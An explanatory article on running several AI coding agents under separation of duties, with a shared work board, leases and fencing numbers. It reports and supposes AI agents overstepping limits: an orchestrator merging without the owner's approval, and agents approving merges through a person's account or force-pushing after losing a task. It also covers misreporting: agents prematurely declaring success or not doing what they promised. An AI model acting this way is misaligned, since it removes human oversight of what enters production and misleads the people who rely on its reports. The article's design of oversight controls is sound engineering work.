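# Coordinating several AI coding agents: separate implementers and reviewers, a shared work board, and an identity for each agent

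## Background: coding agents, pull requests and separation of duties

A coding agent is a language model that repeatedly reads files, edits them, runs commands and reads the output until a programming task is complete. Many developers now run several agents at once on the same codebase. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) gives an example in which one agent fixes a bug, another builds a feature and a third checks existing code. Coordinating agents means deciding which agent does each task, who reviews the result, and how people can find out afterwards what happened.

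On GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, agents started 17% of pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) in March 2026 and over 40% in September, according to GitHub figures in Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU cores* (2026). Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026), which tracks visible agent marks on a sample of public pull requests, put the share at 32.5% in late September. The tracker misses agents that work under a person's name and leave no marks.

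### One change, one agent

Suppose an online shop in London has a small bug. A discount code that should expire at midnight on 30 June still works until 1 a.m., because the server uses Greenwich Mean Time, which is an hour behind British time in summer. Someone files ticket 212 in the team's issue tracker. A developer, Marta, assigns the ticket to herself and starts a coding agent.

Marta gives the agent the text of the ticket. The program around the language model sends it to the model with a list of available commands. The model replies with a command, perhaps a search for the word "expiry". The program runs the command and sends back the output, and the model replies with the next command. The context is everything exchanged so far, and apart from its training the model has no other information. The context has a maximum size, which long files and test logs use up quickly. A session is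 one continuous run of this kind. Its context is lost when it ends, so a session that Marta starts the next morning can draw only on what somebody wrote down, such as the code, the ticket and perhaps a file of notes.

The shop keeps its code in Git, a version-control program that stores a project's history as a chain of commits. A commit is a saved state of all the files, with a message, a time, an author's name and an identifier that Git computes from the contents. A branch is a named line of commits, and customers get the version on the branch named main. The agent makes a new branch for the fix and works on it in a worktree, which *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) describes as a working directory linked to the same Git repository. A separate directory is convenient for one agent and nearly necessary for several, because a directory holds the files of only one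 branch at a time. If two agents shared a directory, each would change the other's files whenever it switched branches.

The agent corrects the date comparison, adds a test, saves both as a commit whose identifier begins 4c1e, and opens a pull request. A pull request is a GitHub page for proposing that a branch be merged into main. It shows the changed lines, the discussion, the test results and a merge button. Treude and Baltes distinguish five roles of pull requests: grouping changes for integration, giving reviewers a place to inspect them, preserving the reasons for them, letting outsiders contribute, and establishing accountability. Accountability here means that a team can look up who proposed and who approved a change, and that access rights govern who may merge.

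Opening the pull request starts continuous integration, in which a server automatically fetches the branch, builds the shop and runs the tests. The tests pass on 4c1e. Marta's colleague Owen then reads the changed lines and asks for one more test, for a code that expires in January, when London time matches the server's. The agent adds it in a new commit, 9b7d.

That commit is now the head revision, the latest version of the pull request and the one that would enter main. The earlier test result was for an older version, so the checks run again, and Owen approves 9b7d. Marta then merges the pull request. The platform allows this because the pull request has met the merge gate, the conditions that the platform enforces before a merge. Here, those conditions are one approval from another account and passing tests.

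Someone who opens this page a year later can see that Marta had the ticket and produced the fix, Owen checked and approved it, and Marta merged it. The agent may not appear on the page, but that does little harm, since one person ran it, watched it and is responsible for the result.

### The same change, three agents, one login

Marta now gives ticket 212 to three agents, each in its own session: an orchestrator that assigns the work and combines the results, an implementer that writes the change, and a reviewer that examines it. All three run on her laptop and use her GitHub login. The shop has not yet turned on the rule that requires an approval.

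| Time | On the platform | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | marta takes ticket 212 | The orchestrator picks the ticket and starts an implementer |
| 09:31 | marta opens a pull request at 4c1e | The implementer opens it |
| 09:38 | marta comments: no test for winter dates | The reviewing agent comments |
| 09:44 | marta pushes 9b7d | The implementer adds the test |
| 09:50 | marta comments: no further problems | The reviewing agent comments |
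| 09:51 | marta merges 9b7d | The orchestrator runs the merge command while Marta is in a meeting |

The code is the same as before, but a reader who has only the middle column sees one developer replying to herself for forty minutes and can no longer answer four questions.

1. Who was meant to do the task? The ticket carries Marta's name, which fits every session on her laptop. A fourth session, also logged in as her, could take the ticket for its own and start a second fix.
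2. Who did it? Git copies the author's name from a settings file, so every commit is Marta's. Some agents add a line about themselves to the commit message, and the Linux kernel project asks for an "Assisted-by" tag on contributions made with AI tools, as Treude and Baltes report. From such a line a reader learns that a tool took part, though not which session it was or on whose instructions it worked.
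3. Who checked it? Here a separate session did. Had the implementer commented on its own work, the page would look exactly the same.
4. Who decided to accept it? Marta may have told the orchestrator that morning to merge whatever passed review. She may equally have told it to wait for her, and it merged anyway.

Requiring an approval would have stopped this particular merge, because GitHub does not let an account approve a pull request that it opened. But if Owen works the same way, his agent could open the next pull request from his account and Marta's reviewing agent could approve it from hers. GitHub would then allow the merge, and it would look as if two colleagues had checked each other's work. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a similar problem at a fintech startup, where 71 of 263 merges rested only on approvals that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

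### Where separation of duties comes from

The approval rule is an instance of separation of duties, under which no single party can both make a change and approve it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), contains an early statement of the idea for computers. One of its eight design principles is "separation of privilege", credited to R. Needham, which holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Once it is locked, different parties can hold the two keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way, as do nuclear weapons that fire only if two people both give the correct command.

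The 1975 principle allows programs, organisations or individuals to hold the keys, so it does not rule out an agent. But it requires the keys to be separate, and two agents that can both use Marta's login share one key.

David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, brought the accountants' version of separation of duties to computer security in 1987. They argued that military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, whereas a business has more to fear from data being changed wrongly, through fraud or error. Their integrity model has two main parts. First, people may alter important data only through approved programs that leave it in a valid state. Clark and Wilson called such an operation a "well-formed transaction". Second, an organisation should divide a job into steps that different people carry out. In purchasing, for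 example, one clerk places the order, another records the delivery and a third authorises the payment, because a clerk who did all three could pay for goods that never arrived.

To enforce the division, the computer keeps a list of which user may run which program on which data. It has to verify each user's identity and log enough detail for someone to reconstruct each operation later. Whoever certifies a program for the list may not also run it. On a code platform, these requirements correspond fairly directly to the login, the project history, and the rules on who may change the merge gate. Clerks who conspire can still defeat the scheme, and Clark and Wilson did not claim otherwise.

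The paper quickly prompted a workshop in Massachusetts, which had convened by October 1987, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. Nash and Poland, of the British firm Gamma Secure Systems, did not accept all of the paper's details. They examined a commercial product widely used to protect financial transactions and found that it failed Clark and Wilson's rules, even though it implemented a sensible policy that included separation of duty. This suggests that the rules are one way to reach the aim and not a definition of it.

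Nash and Poland also gave an example of a *dynamic* separation of duty, in which what a person has already done to an item limits what that person may do to it next. Code review follows the same rule. Owen may write Monday's change and approve Tuesday's, but he may not write and approve the same change. A three-person team could hardly work if each member were allowed only to write or only to review. The rule depends heavily on identity, because the gate can apply it only by comparing the account that opened a change with the account that approved it.

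### The assumption that an account stands for a person

That comparison protects anything only if different accounts belong to different people. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary distinguishes a *principal* from a *user*. A principal is the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". "User", they note, is a word people apply imprecisely to the individual who is accountable. They call a principal that several individuals may use a "protection group". Because the system grants authorisations to principals, the organisation has to ensure from outside the system that each one corresponds to a single person, by giving every employee a login and forbidding them to share it.

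Code platforms, and the controls companies build on them, inherited the assumption that a change's author and reviewer are different people. A GitHub approval consists of an account, a revision, a state and a time, and Manji points out that separation-of-duties controls treat it as evidence that a second person examined the change.

Agents break the assumption because a coding agent usually starts on a developer's machine with whatever credentials are already there, so it acts in the developer's name unless somebody sets up an alternative. Office workers lent each other passwords long before this, and Manji grants that agents brought no new kind of control failure, only far more frequent occasions for the old ones. An office assistant who occasionally approves an invoice in the manager's name can probably say later which invoices those were. Nobody could do that for dozens of approvals a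 day, let alone for the more than 30,000 changes that, according to Manji, Anthropic reports merging daily.

Giving each agent its own account would solve only part of this problem. Separation of duties protects against mistakes only when the two parties are unlikely to make the same one, and two sessions of the same language model may well overlook the same bug. Experiments are needed to show whether a second agent's review is a useful check.

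### Three devices and an audit trail

Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 blog posts, policies and announcements about pull requests and agents. Of these, 21 described unclear responsibility for changes as a problem, and only five presented agent identities as a way to provide accountability. Vendors produced 22 of the 50 documents, so these counts reflect what people are discussing, not what most teams do.

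Three devices, used together, can recover most of what Marta's shared login hid:

- A work board, the shared record of tasks with the state, owner and dependencies of each, answers who was meant to do the task.
- Agent identities, meaning accounts or cryptographic names that each belong to one agent or agent role and to no person, answer who did it.
- Divided roles, under which an implementer never reviews its own change, answer who checked it.

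All three feed an audit trail, the records from which somebody else can later reconstruct what happened and on whose authority. The trail must also show who decided to accept the change. Someone has to record that decision separately, because a merge under the correct account could have followed an instruction, relied on a standing permission or had no permission at all. It also matters who can write to the trail, since an agent that holds Marta's login can edit her comments. Saltzer and Schroeder had doubts about relying on records of a breach in place of stronger protection, because a clever intruder can undo both the damage and the evidence of it.

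## Deciding whether to use several agents and which roles to give them

A team with a list of tickets can give them all to one agent, pair an implementer with a reviewer, or have an orchestrator hand tasks to several implementers. Several implementers may finish sooner because they work in parallel. A reviewer may catch mistakes that the implementer missed, but waiting for the review usually delays the change. Most published experiments concern parallel work and provide little evidence about review.

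### How much time parallel work can save

Suppose Marta has ten tickets, and each takes an agent 30 minutes. One agent would need 300 minutes, while five agents doing two tickets each would finish in 60.

Now suppose three of the tickets change the same file, so Marta has the agents do them in order. Those three take 90 minutes however many agents she starts. In general, if the tasks add up to W minutes, the longest chain of tasks that must run in order takes L minutes, and there are n agents, the finishing time T obeys

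T ≥ max(W/n, L)

For Marta that is max(300/5, 90) = 90 minutes. One agent works through the chain while the other four finish the remaining seven tickets in 60 minutes. Four agents would also take 90 minutes in total, because three of them can finish the seven tickets in that time. The speed-up cannot exceed W/L, which is about 3.3 here, however many agents she adds.

Marta could also ignore the order and start all three tickets at once. She then risks merge conflicts, which occur when two branches change the same lines and Git cannot combine them automatically. Suppose the first change merges cleanly and the other two each need a repair of r minutes. The repairs have to happen one after the other, because each must fit the latest version of main. If the repairs start after the agents have written all ten changes, the total is 60 + 2r minutes.

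| Arrangement | Minutes until all ten changes are ready |
|---|---|
| One agent | 300 |
| Five agents, no shared file | 60 |
| Five agents, three tickets in order | 90 |
| Five agents, all at once, 10-minute repairs | 80 |
| Five agents, all at once, 30-minute repairs | 120 |

The gamble pays off only if a repair takes less than 15 minutes, and that time has to include rerunning the tests.

Human review sets another limit. If Owen spends 10 minutes on each change, he needs 100 minutes to review ten, and he can't start until the first changes arrive after 30 minutes. The batch therefore takes at least 130 minutes, even with ten agents that never wait for him.

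More agents also use more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents on a set of application development tasks. Total use, which determines the bill, kept rising beyond eight, so a team of that size is not necessarily the cheapest or the best.

### Cursor's move from equal agents to planners and workers

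Conflicts depend heavily on how a team divides the work. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin described how Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried to coordinate up to hundreds of agents on one project.

The agents in the first design had equal standing. Each read a shared file to see what the others were doing, locked the file, took a task and updated the file. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it, and others wrote to the file without locking it. Twenty agents completed about as much work as two or three. Lin then replaced the locks with a rule that a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. The new rule was more robust, but the agents still mostly made small, safe changes, and none took on the hard parts of the project.

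*Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's longer account from early 2026, describes the designs that followed. In one, a planner wrote the plan, an executor led the work, workers carried out the tasks, and an independent judge decided after each round whether to run another. Coordination improved, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and the plan could not change until the next round. Lin then dropped the judge and had the executor do the planning. The executor now had nine duties, including reviewing and merging code, and it began to stall, write code itself and declare the project finished too early.

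In the final design, planners divide the goal into tasks and write no code. A planner can pass part of its area to a subplanner, which can do the same. Each worker does one task in its own copy of the repository, never communicates with other workers, and reports to the planner that requested the task. The system spent a week building a web browser and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Lin told Simon Willison in a January 2026 interview that most commits had no merge conflicts, because the program running the agents divided the tasks well.

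These are a company's reports on its own system, and Lin did not run a single agent on the same project with the same budget. The closest thing to a baseline is an early attempt in which Claude Opus 4.5, working alone, lost track of the plan and kept announcing success. Cursor also never intended the browser for outside use. When Lin required every commit to be fully correct, the system nearly stopped because many agents went to fix the same small error. He chose to accept a small, steady number of errors and suggested a separate branch that an agent cleans up before release. An online shop that takes payments could hardly accept such errors on its main branch.

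In July 2026 Cursor tested its old system against a new one by having each rebuild the database program SQLite in Rust, using only SQLite's manual. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the old system running Grok 4.5 made 68,000 commits in two hours and accumulated over 70,000 merge conflicts. One file accounted for 7,771 of those conflicts, which involved 1,173 agents. The number of conflicts is hard to reconcile with the January interview, although the agents were now committing at about 34 times the browser project's peak rate.

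The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts, and its most contested file had 47. Its planners recorded design decisions in shared documents to address what Cursor calls "split-brain design", in which two planners unknowingly build the same thing in different ways. A neutral agent resolved the conflicts that remained.

The new system eventually passed the whole test suite in every configuration. A run with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and the cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, compared with $5,153 with Opus in both roles. The chart labels the more expensive run "solo" because it used only one model, though it still used many agents. The experiment therefore supports one way of organising many agents over another, but it doesn't show that many agents work better than one.

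### Pairs of agents on overlapping features

Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *CooperBench*. They wrote 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task has two compatible features that touch overlapping code. In the paired setting, each agent saw only its own feature and worked in its own container, a sealed-off copy of the environment. The agents could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the two changes and ran the tests for both features. In the solo setting, one agent built both features.

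Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent. On a subset of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The subset was evidently easier than the full benchmark, so the decline is more informative than the individual success rates.

Messages took up as much as 20% of the agents' steps and reduced merge conflicts, but they did not significantly raise the success rate. Pairs that opened with a plan had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the others. Agreeing on who edits which lines prevents a conflict in Git, but the two changes can still be incompatible. For example, if two agents in Marta's shop edited separate parts of the discount module, Git would merge their changes without reporting a conflict even if one agent's code stored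 a discount as a percentage and the other's read it as pence.

Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, an agent had been told its partner's plan but proceeded as if the partner's code would not exist. In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised, and the remaining 26% failed because of poor communication, such as unanswered questions. Neither agent could see the other's files, so neither could check the other's claim that a function was finished.

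CooperBench is a hard test of parallel work. Its features overlap by design and are small enough for one agent to build both, so a sensible orchestrator would not have split them between two agents. The success rate also does not measure any time that a pair saves.

Newer models alone have not removed the problem. *Relic* (2026), published in September, reran 47 of the pairs with Claude Opus 4.6. A single agent succeeded on 26 and the standard pair of agents on 13, again half. A pair of agents organised by the Relic system, still without a permanent leader, succeeded on 28. Relic's developers were testing their own product, and its lead of two tasks over the single agent could easily be chance. The improvement from 13 to 28 is much larger and suggests that how a pair is organised matters a great deal.

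*The Specification Gap* (March 2026) splits a piece of code between two agents and varies the specification they receive. A single agent's score ranged from about 88% to 55% across the four levels of specification. Two agents splitting the same work scored about 30 points lower at nearly every level, so changing the specification did not close the gap. The gap averaged 31.5 points for Claude Sonnet and 32.3 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

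### When a team beats one agent on the same budget

A team may also win simply because it uses more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, controlled for this by giving one agent and a team the same total number of steps. They tested four kinds of team:

- independent agents whose outputs a final step joins together
- agents under an orchestrator
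- agents that all exchange messages with each other
- a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct messages.

The study covers 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark, with models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On financial analysis, the team with an orchestrator scored 63.1% and the single agent 34.9%. The team's members could research company filings, news and operations separately. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every team scored lower than the single agent, by 39% to 70% in relative terms. In one run, one agent looked up a recipe, another checked an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third did necessary work.

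On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real GitHub issues, no team design beat a single agent, though fixing one issue leaves little work to divide among agents. The single agent solved 52.2% of the issues, the hybrid team 51.1%, the team with an orchestrator 50.6%, the fully connected team 49.4% and the independent agents 44.4%. Each of eight models attempted only 20 issues, so the hybrid team solved about two fewer than the single agent out of 160. The independent agents solved about twelve fewer, which is more convincing evidence of a difference.

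Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent already succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This threshold comes from a statistical model in which the direct effect of more agents is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's success rate in standard deviations from the average. The effect changes sign at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. However, the 0.040 has a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, and that uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it. The model explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on configurations it was not fitted to. It is better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of those configurations.

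Results from 2026 support the general tendency more than the 45% threshold. *TeamBench* (May 2026) compares single agents with teams whose members have separate roles and sandboxes (closed-off environments for running commands). Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 20.0 percentage points from the team and GPT-5.4 gained 15.6. Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest model, rose only from 35.6% to 37.8%, and GPT-5.4 Mini lost 4.4 points. All the single agents scored well below 45%, so a fixed threshold would have predicted gains for all of them. The gains also don't show how much checking helps, since better planning may contribute as much.

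### Matching the arrangement to the work

One agent is the reasonable default when a task's steps depend on each other or its changes all fall in the same few files. For example, ticket 212, the discount code that expired an hour late, needs a change of only a few lines, and dividing it among implementers would add messages and conflicts.

Adding a reviewer makes sense when a mistake would do more harm than waiting for a review, as it might in code that sets prices. If only one of the two agents writes code, they avoid the conflicts seen in CooperBench. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also argues for a single writing agent. However, tests of parallel writing cannot show whether the reviewer finds enough mistakes to justify the wait.

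A larger team works well when there are many tasks in separate files, the interfaces are settled in advance, and tests quickly show when the combined changes don't work together. Converting a large codebase from one language or framework to another often meets these conditions. The Decoder reports that 64 instances of a prerelease Claude Fable 5 wrote over a million lines in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000, while moving the JavaScript program Bun from Zig to Rust.

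Before starting a team of agents, Marta can list the files each task is likely to change and find the longest chain of tasks that must be done in order. If that chain is half of the total work, adding agents can at most halve the time.

### What each role may read, write and decide

Cursor calls its orchestrators planners and its implementers workers, and Gas Town, another system for running many agents, uses its own names. A role's permissions describe it more reliably than its name does. The following division of roles would suit a small team like Marta's.

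| Role | May read | May write | May decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Tickets, code, progress reports | Tasks and assignments, no code | How to divide and order the work |
| Implementer | Its task and the codebase | Its own branch and pull request | How to carry out the task |
| Reviewer | The task, the changed lines, the codebase, test results | Comments and a verdict, no code | Whether to ask for changes |
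| Integrator | Reviewed pull requests, main, test results | Conflict repairs and permitted merges | The order in which changes enter main |

An orchestrator that also writes code can become overloaded, like Lin's executor, and it would be assigning work to itself and judging the result. A reviewer that is allowed to edit the branch has a similar problem, because if it fixes a bug, no independent reviewer has checked the fix. It should describe the bug and leave the fix to the implementer.

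If the integrator resolves a conflict by rewriting lines, it creates a new head revision that the reviewer has never seen. For example, if Owen approved 9b7d and the integrator then changed its date comparison to fit another ticket, the tests and the review should both run again on the new commit.

Lin removed the integrator from the browser project because hundreds of workers were queuing behind it. With five implementers, the queue is much shorter and a person can do the integration. Cursor later used a neutral agent to handle conflicts, which suggests that a person or agent still had to be responsible for that work after the integrator was removed.

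Written instructions do not enforce these limits. An agent told not to edit code can still edit it if it has the edit command, so the team should withhold the command or the write access it requires.

### Which decisions developers keep for themselves

The table doesn't show which roles people should fill. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) studied this question in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*. They first examined the writings of four early adopters from 2025, all of whom let agents write code but held themselves fully accountable for the result. They then surveyed developers in August and September 2026, asking who should do each of 19 activities. Of the 242 usable responses, 171 came from developers who regularly used coding agents.

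| Activity, as rated by agent users | Human alone or mainly | About equally | Agent alone or mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting what a task must achieve | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Splitting work into reviewable pieces | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing and checking with tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Reviewing a change for problems | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Judging that a change is ready to ship | 86% | 8% | 6% |

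The early adopters had split the work themselves, so part of the orchestrator's job seems to have moved towards agents within a year. Opinion on review was evenly divided. The survey did not distinguish between an agent that checks its own change and a separate reviewing agent, and it recorded what respondents thought should happen, which may differ from what they do. The researchers recruited respondents through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

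Even so, 86% of these users would leave the decision to ship wholly or mainly to a person. The orchestrator made that decision itself when it merged 9b7d during Marta's meeting.

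## Building the work board: task records, claims and dependencies

Five implementers sharing ten tickets need one place to find out which tickets are free. A work board gives each task a record that every agent can read, and a program changes those records only under fixed rules. Most of the rules come from databases, which have handled simultaneous users for decades. In *Multi-Agent Systems Have a Distributed Systems Problem*, Meiklejohn (2026) argues that frameworks for teams of agents mostly don't use these rules. Meiklejohn points out that a feed of messages shows an agent what the others have produced, but not whether the agent is reading an old version or whether two agents are about to write conflicting changes.

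### What a task record contains

Here is the record of ticket 212 at 09:10:30 one morning, shortly after an implementer named impl-1 has taken the ticket.

| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | shop-212 | Branches, commits and reviews can refer to the task |
| Acceptance criteria | A code that ends on 30 June stops working at midnight London time; tests cover a summer date and a winter date | Implementer and reviewer work to the same definition of done |
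| Dependencies | None | The board offers the task only when earlier work is in main |
| Files in scope | discounts.py, test_discounts.py | The orchestrator can spot tasks that would collide |
| Owner | impl-1 | Other agents leave the task alone |
| State | Claimed | Everyone can see what has to happen next |
| Version | 8 | Goes up by one with every change to the record |
| Fencing number | 1 | Goes up by one with every claim |
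| Lease expiry | 09:15:02 | The task becomes free again if impl-1 dies |
| Links | Branch, pull request, head revision, review | A reader can get from the task to the code and the verdict |

An implementer should not be able to edit the acceptance criteria, because it could then make the task easier instead of finishing it. Most agent users in the survey by Ververs and colleagues would leave the decision about criteria to people, so Marta would write them herself or confirm the orchestrator's draft. The links should include the exact revision that the reviewer examined, because a link to the pull request alone would not show whether Owen had approved 4c1e or 9b7d.

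Identifiers such as 212 work as long as one server assigns them. Beads, an open-source issue tracker for coding agents, originally numbered its tasks bd-1, bd-2 and so on. According to Beads' *bd* (2025), these numbers often collided when several agents or branches created tasks at once, and version 0.20.1 replaced them with short hashes such as bd-a1b2. Beads computes the hash from the task's title, description, creator and creation time, plus an extra value that separates duplicates.

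Short hashes can occasionally collide. Gas Town (2026), a program that manages teams of agents and keeps its tasks in Beads, uses identifiers with five letters or digits after a prefix, which allows 36⁵, or about 60 million, combinations. Among 1,000 tasks with random identifiers, the chance that any two match is roughly 1,000² / (2 × 36⁵), or 0.8%. Beads lengthens the hash when a collision occurs.

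### States and who may change them

A task that nobody has taken is open. It is ready once the board shows every task it depends on as accepted. It then moves as follows.

```
         claim             submit              accept
  ready ---------> claimed ---------> in review ---------> accepted
    ^               |  ^                  |
    | release or    |  | claim            | ask for changes
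    | lease expiry  |  |                  v
    +---------------+  +---------- changes requested
```

Each arrow belongs to one role, and the program behind the board refuses the change if anyone else attempts it.

| Change of state | Who may make it | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Ready to claimed | An implementer | Nobody has changed the record since the implementer read it |
| Claimed to ready | The owner, or the board's timer | The owner gives up the task, or its lease has run out |
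| Claimed to in review | The owner | The record links to a pull request and its head revision |
| In review to changes requested | The reviewer | The reviewer did not write the change |
| Changes requested to claimed | An implementer | The same as for a first claim |
| In review to accepted | The integrator | The change has met the merge gate and is in main |

The orchestrator creates tasks and may propose an owner, but the implementer still has to claim the task. Beads' *Agent Coordination* also recommends that a coordinator assign each task and the agent then claim it before starting. This makes it easy to distinguish a proposal that an agent never claimed from work in progress.

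The original implementer's session may have ended by the time a reviewer asks for changes. A new session can claim the task and continue on the existing pull request if the earlier session left adequate notes.

Beads and the task list in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, both have only three task states, roughly open, in progress and done. A team has to represent review some other way, for example with the "needs-review" label that Beads suggests. It also has to decide when to mark a task done, because if an implementer closes its task when it finishes writing, the dependent tasks become ready before anyone has reviewed or merged the code they need. Marta should have the integrator close tasks, and only after the merge. Beads also has gates, which hold back a step until a person signs off, a timer runs out or a GitHub pull request reaches the required point.

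### Claiming a task so that only one agent gets it

Suppose the board is a plain list that agents read and edit. Two implementers finish their previous tickets at about the same moment.

| Time | What happens | Owner on the board |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10:00 | impl-1 lists the free tickets and picks 212 | None |
| 09:10:01 | impl-2 lists the free tickets and picks 212 | None |
| 09:10:02 | impl-1 enters itself as owner | impl-1 |
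| 09:10:03 | impl-2 enters itself as owner | impl-2 |
| 09:31 | impl-1 opens a pull request | impl-2 |
| 09:34 | impl-2 opens another pull request for the same bug | impl-2 |

Neither agent broke a rule. *bd-claim*, an add-on for Beads, was written for cases like this, where several agents start together, see the same top ticket and all begin work on it.

The remedy is a compare-and-set, the rule with which Lin replaced Cursor's locks: a write fails if the record has changed since the writer read it. When impl-1 listed the tickets, the record for 212 was at version 7. Its claim includes that number:

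```sql
UPDATE tasks
SET owner = 'impl-1', state = 'claimed', version = 8,
    fence = fence + 1, lease_expires = '09:15:02'
WHERE id = 'shop-212' AND state = 'open' AND version = 7;
```

The database applies competing updates to one record in sequence. The update from impl-1 requires version 7, which matches the record, so it changes the record and raises the version to 8. A second later, the update from impl-2 also requires version 7 and changes nothing because the record is now at version 8. The database reports that no records changed, so impl-2 requests another ticket.

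Checking the version also catches other changes. If the orchestrator had added a dependency to 212 after impl-1 read the record, the version would have gone up and the claim would have failed, even though the ticket was still open.

### Leases: freeing the tasks of dead agents

An ordinary claim lasts until its owner releases it, so a task stays claimed if the agent holding it crashes. Lin's locks at Cursor had this problem too. A lease solves it by giving the claim an end time, which the agent keeps extending while it works.

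In Beads, an agent renews its lease with a "heartbeat" command. Beads' *bd reclaim* describes a second command that finds tasks whose leases expired more than a set time ago, 10 minutes by default, then removes the owner and reopens them. Beads describes that delay as twice the length of the lease, so the lease appears to last 5 minutes. If an agent stops working, its task therefore becomes free about 15 minutes after the last renewal, plus the wait until the second command next runs. That command doesn't run by itself, so Marta needs a scheduled job for it.

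tx, another task tracker, uses a different default lease of 30 minutes per claim. A long lease leaves a dead agent's ticket idle, but a short one can expire while an agent is only paused, so the agent loses its ticket. Frequent renewal reduces the second risk, but in Beads every renewal adds a commit to the board's history, according to Beads' *bd heartbeat*. Five agents that each renew once a minute would add 2,400 commits in an eight-hour day.

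The program that runs the agent should renew the lease, because a language model cannot issue another command while it waits for a ten-minute test run, and it has a poor sense of time. But automatic renewals only show that the program is running. The model could repeat the same failed fix for hours while its lease stays valid. Gas Town's monitoring screen distinguishes the two problems by listing agents whose session has died as "zombies" and agents that hold a task without making progress as "stalled" or worse. Marta could get much the same effect by limiting the total time per claim to, say, two hours, after which a person looks at the ticket.

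### Fencing numbers: stopping an agent that comes back late

An agent that has lost its lease may still be running. Suppose impl-1's container freezes for half an hour and the board reassigns task 212 to impl-3. When impl-1 resumes, nothing in its context shows the gap, so it runs its next command. Checking the lease before every command would not fully prevent this, because the freeze could come between the check and the command.

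The program that receives the work therefore has to check each change. Each claim comes with a fencing number, one higher than the previous claim's. The agent sends its number with every change, and the receiving program rejects any change whose number is lower than the latest one. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that attaches such a number to every file operation, so a replaced agent can no longer write even if it is still running.

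With all three mechanisms in use that morning, impl-1 holds a 5-minute lease and renews it every minute, and the board waits another 10 minutes after the lease expires.

| Time | What happens | Fencing number |
|---|---|---|
| 09:10:02 | impl-1 claims 212 | 1 |
| 09:10:03 | impl-2 tries to claim 212, fails and takes 215 | 1 |
| 09:14:02 | impl-1 renews for the last time before its container freezes | 1 |
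| 09:19:02 | The lease expires | 1 |
| 09:29:02 | The board returns 212 to ready | 1 |
| 09:30 | impl-3 claims 212 | 2 |
| 09:44 | impl-1 resumes and submits its change with number 1; the board rejects it | 2 |
| 09:52 | impl-3 submits its change with number 2; the ticket goes to review | 2 |

Because of the freeze, the shop loses impl-1's work, and nobody works on the ticket for about 16 minutes. Only one change needs review, and it comes from the agent named on the board.

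The board's rejection does not protect the code, because GitHub has no field for a fencing number. Git normally refuses a push when the branch has commits the agent lacks, but the agent can get past this by merging or forcing the push. Marta could give push access only to a small program that checks the number before passing on an agent's changes. A simpler option is to put the number in the branch name, for example 212-claim-1 and 212-claim-2. A late push from impl-1 then goes to an abandoned branch, and the board accepts a pull request only from the branch with the current number. This prevents accidents, but an agent that can push to any branch could still write to its successor's.

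Beads partly protects against an agent that keeps working after losing its task. Only the current owner can renew a lease. If the task has been reassigned, the renewal fails, which signals the previous owner to stop. Until it next tries to renew, however, that agent can still push code.

### Finding the tasks that are ready

A query can pick out the open tasks whose dependencies the board has accepted:

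```sql
SELECT t.id FROM tasks t
WHERE t.state = 'open' AND NOT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM dependencies d JOIN tasks b ON b.id = d.needs
  WHERE d.task = t.id AND b.state <> 'accepted')
ORDER BY t.priority;
```

The inner part looks for a dependency that is still unfinished. If it finds one, the outer part leaves the task out.

Three of Marta's ten tickets change discounts.py, so she makes 213 depend on 212 and 214 depend on 213. At the start, the query returns eight tickets: 212 and the seven outside this chain. Each ticket takes an agent 30 minutes, and Owen spends 10 minutes on each review. If he always reviews the chain first, 212 is accepted after 40 minutes, 213 after 80 and 214 after 120. The chain takes 30 minutes longer than it would without review. The whole batch still takes 130 minutes, because Owen has nothing to review for the first 30 minutes and his ten reviews take another 100.

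Marta could let 213 start from the unreviewed branch of 212. That would save time if Owen approved 212 unchanged, but an agent might have to redo part of 213 if he didn't.

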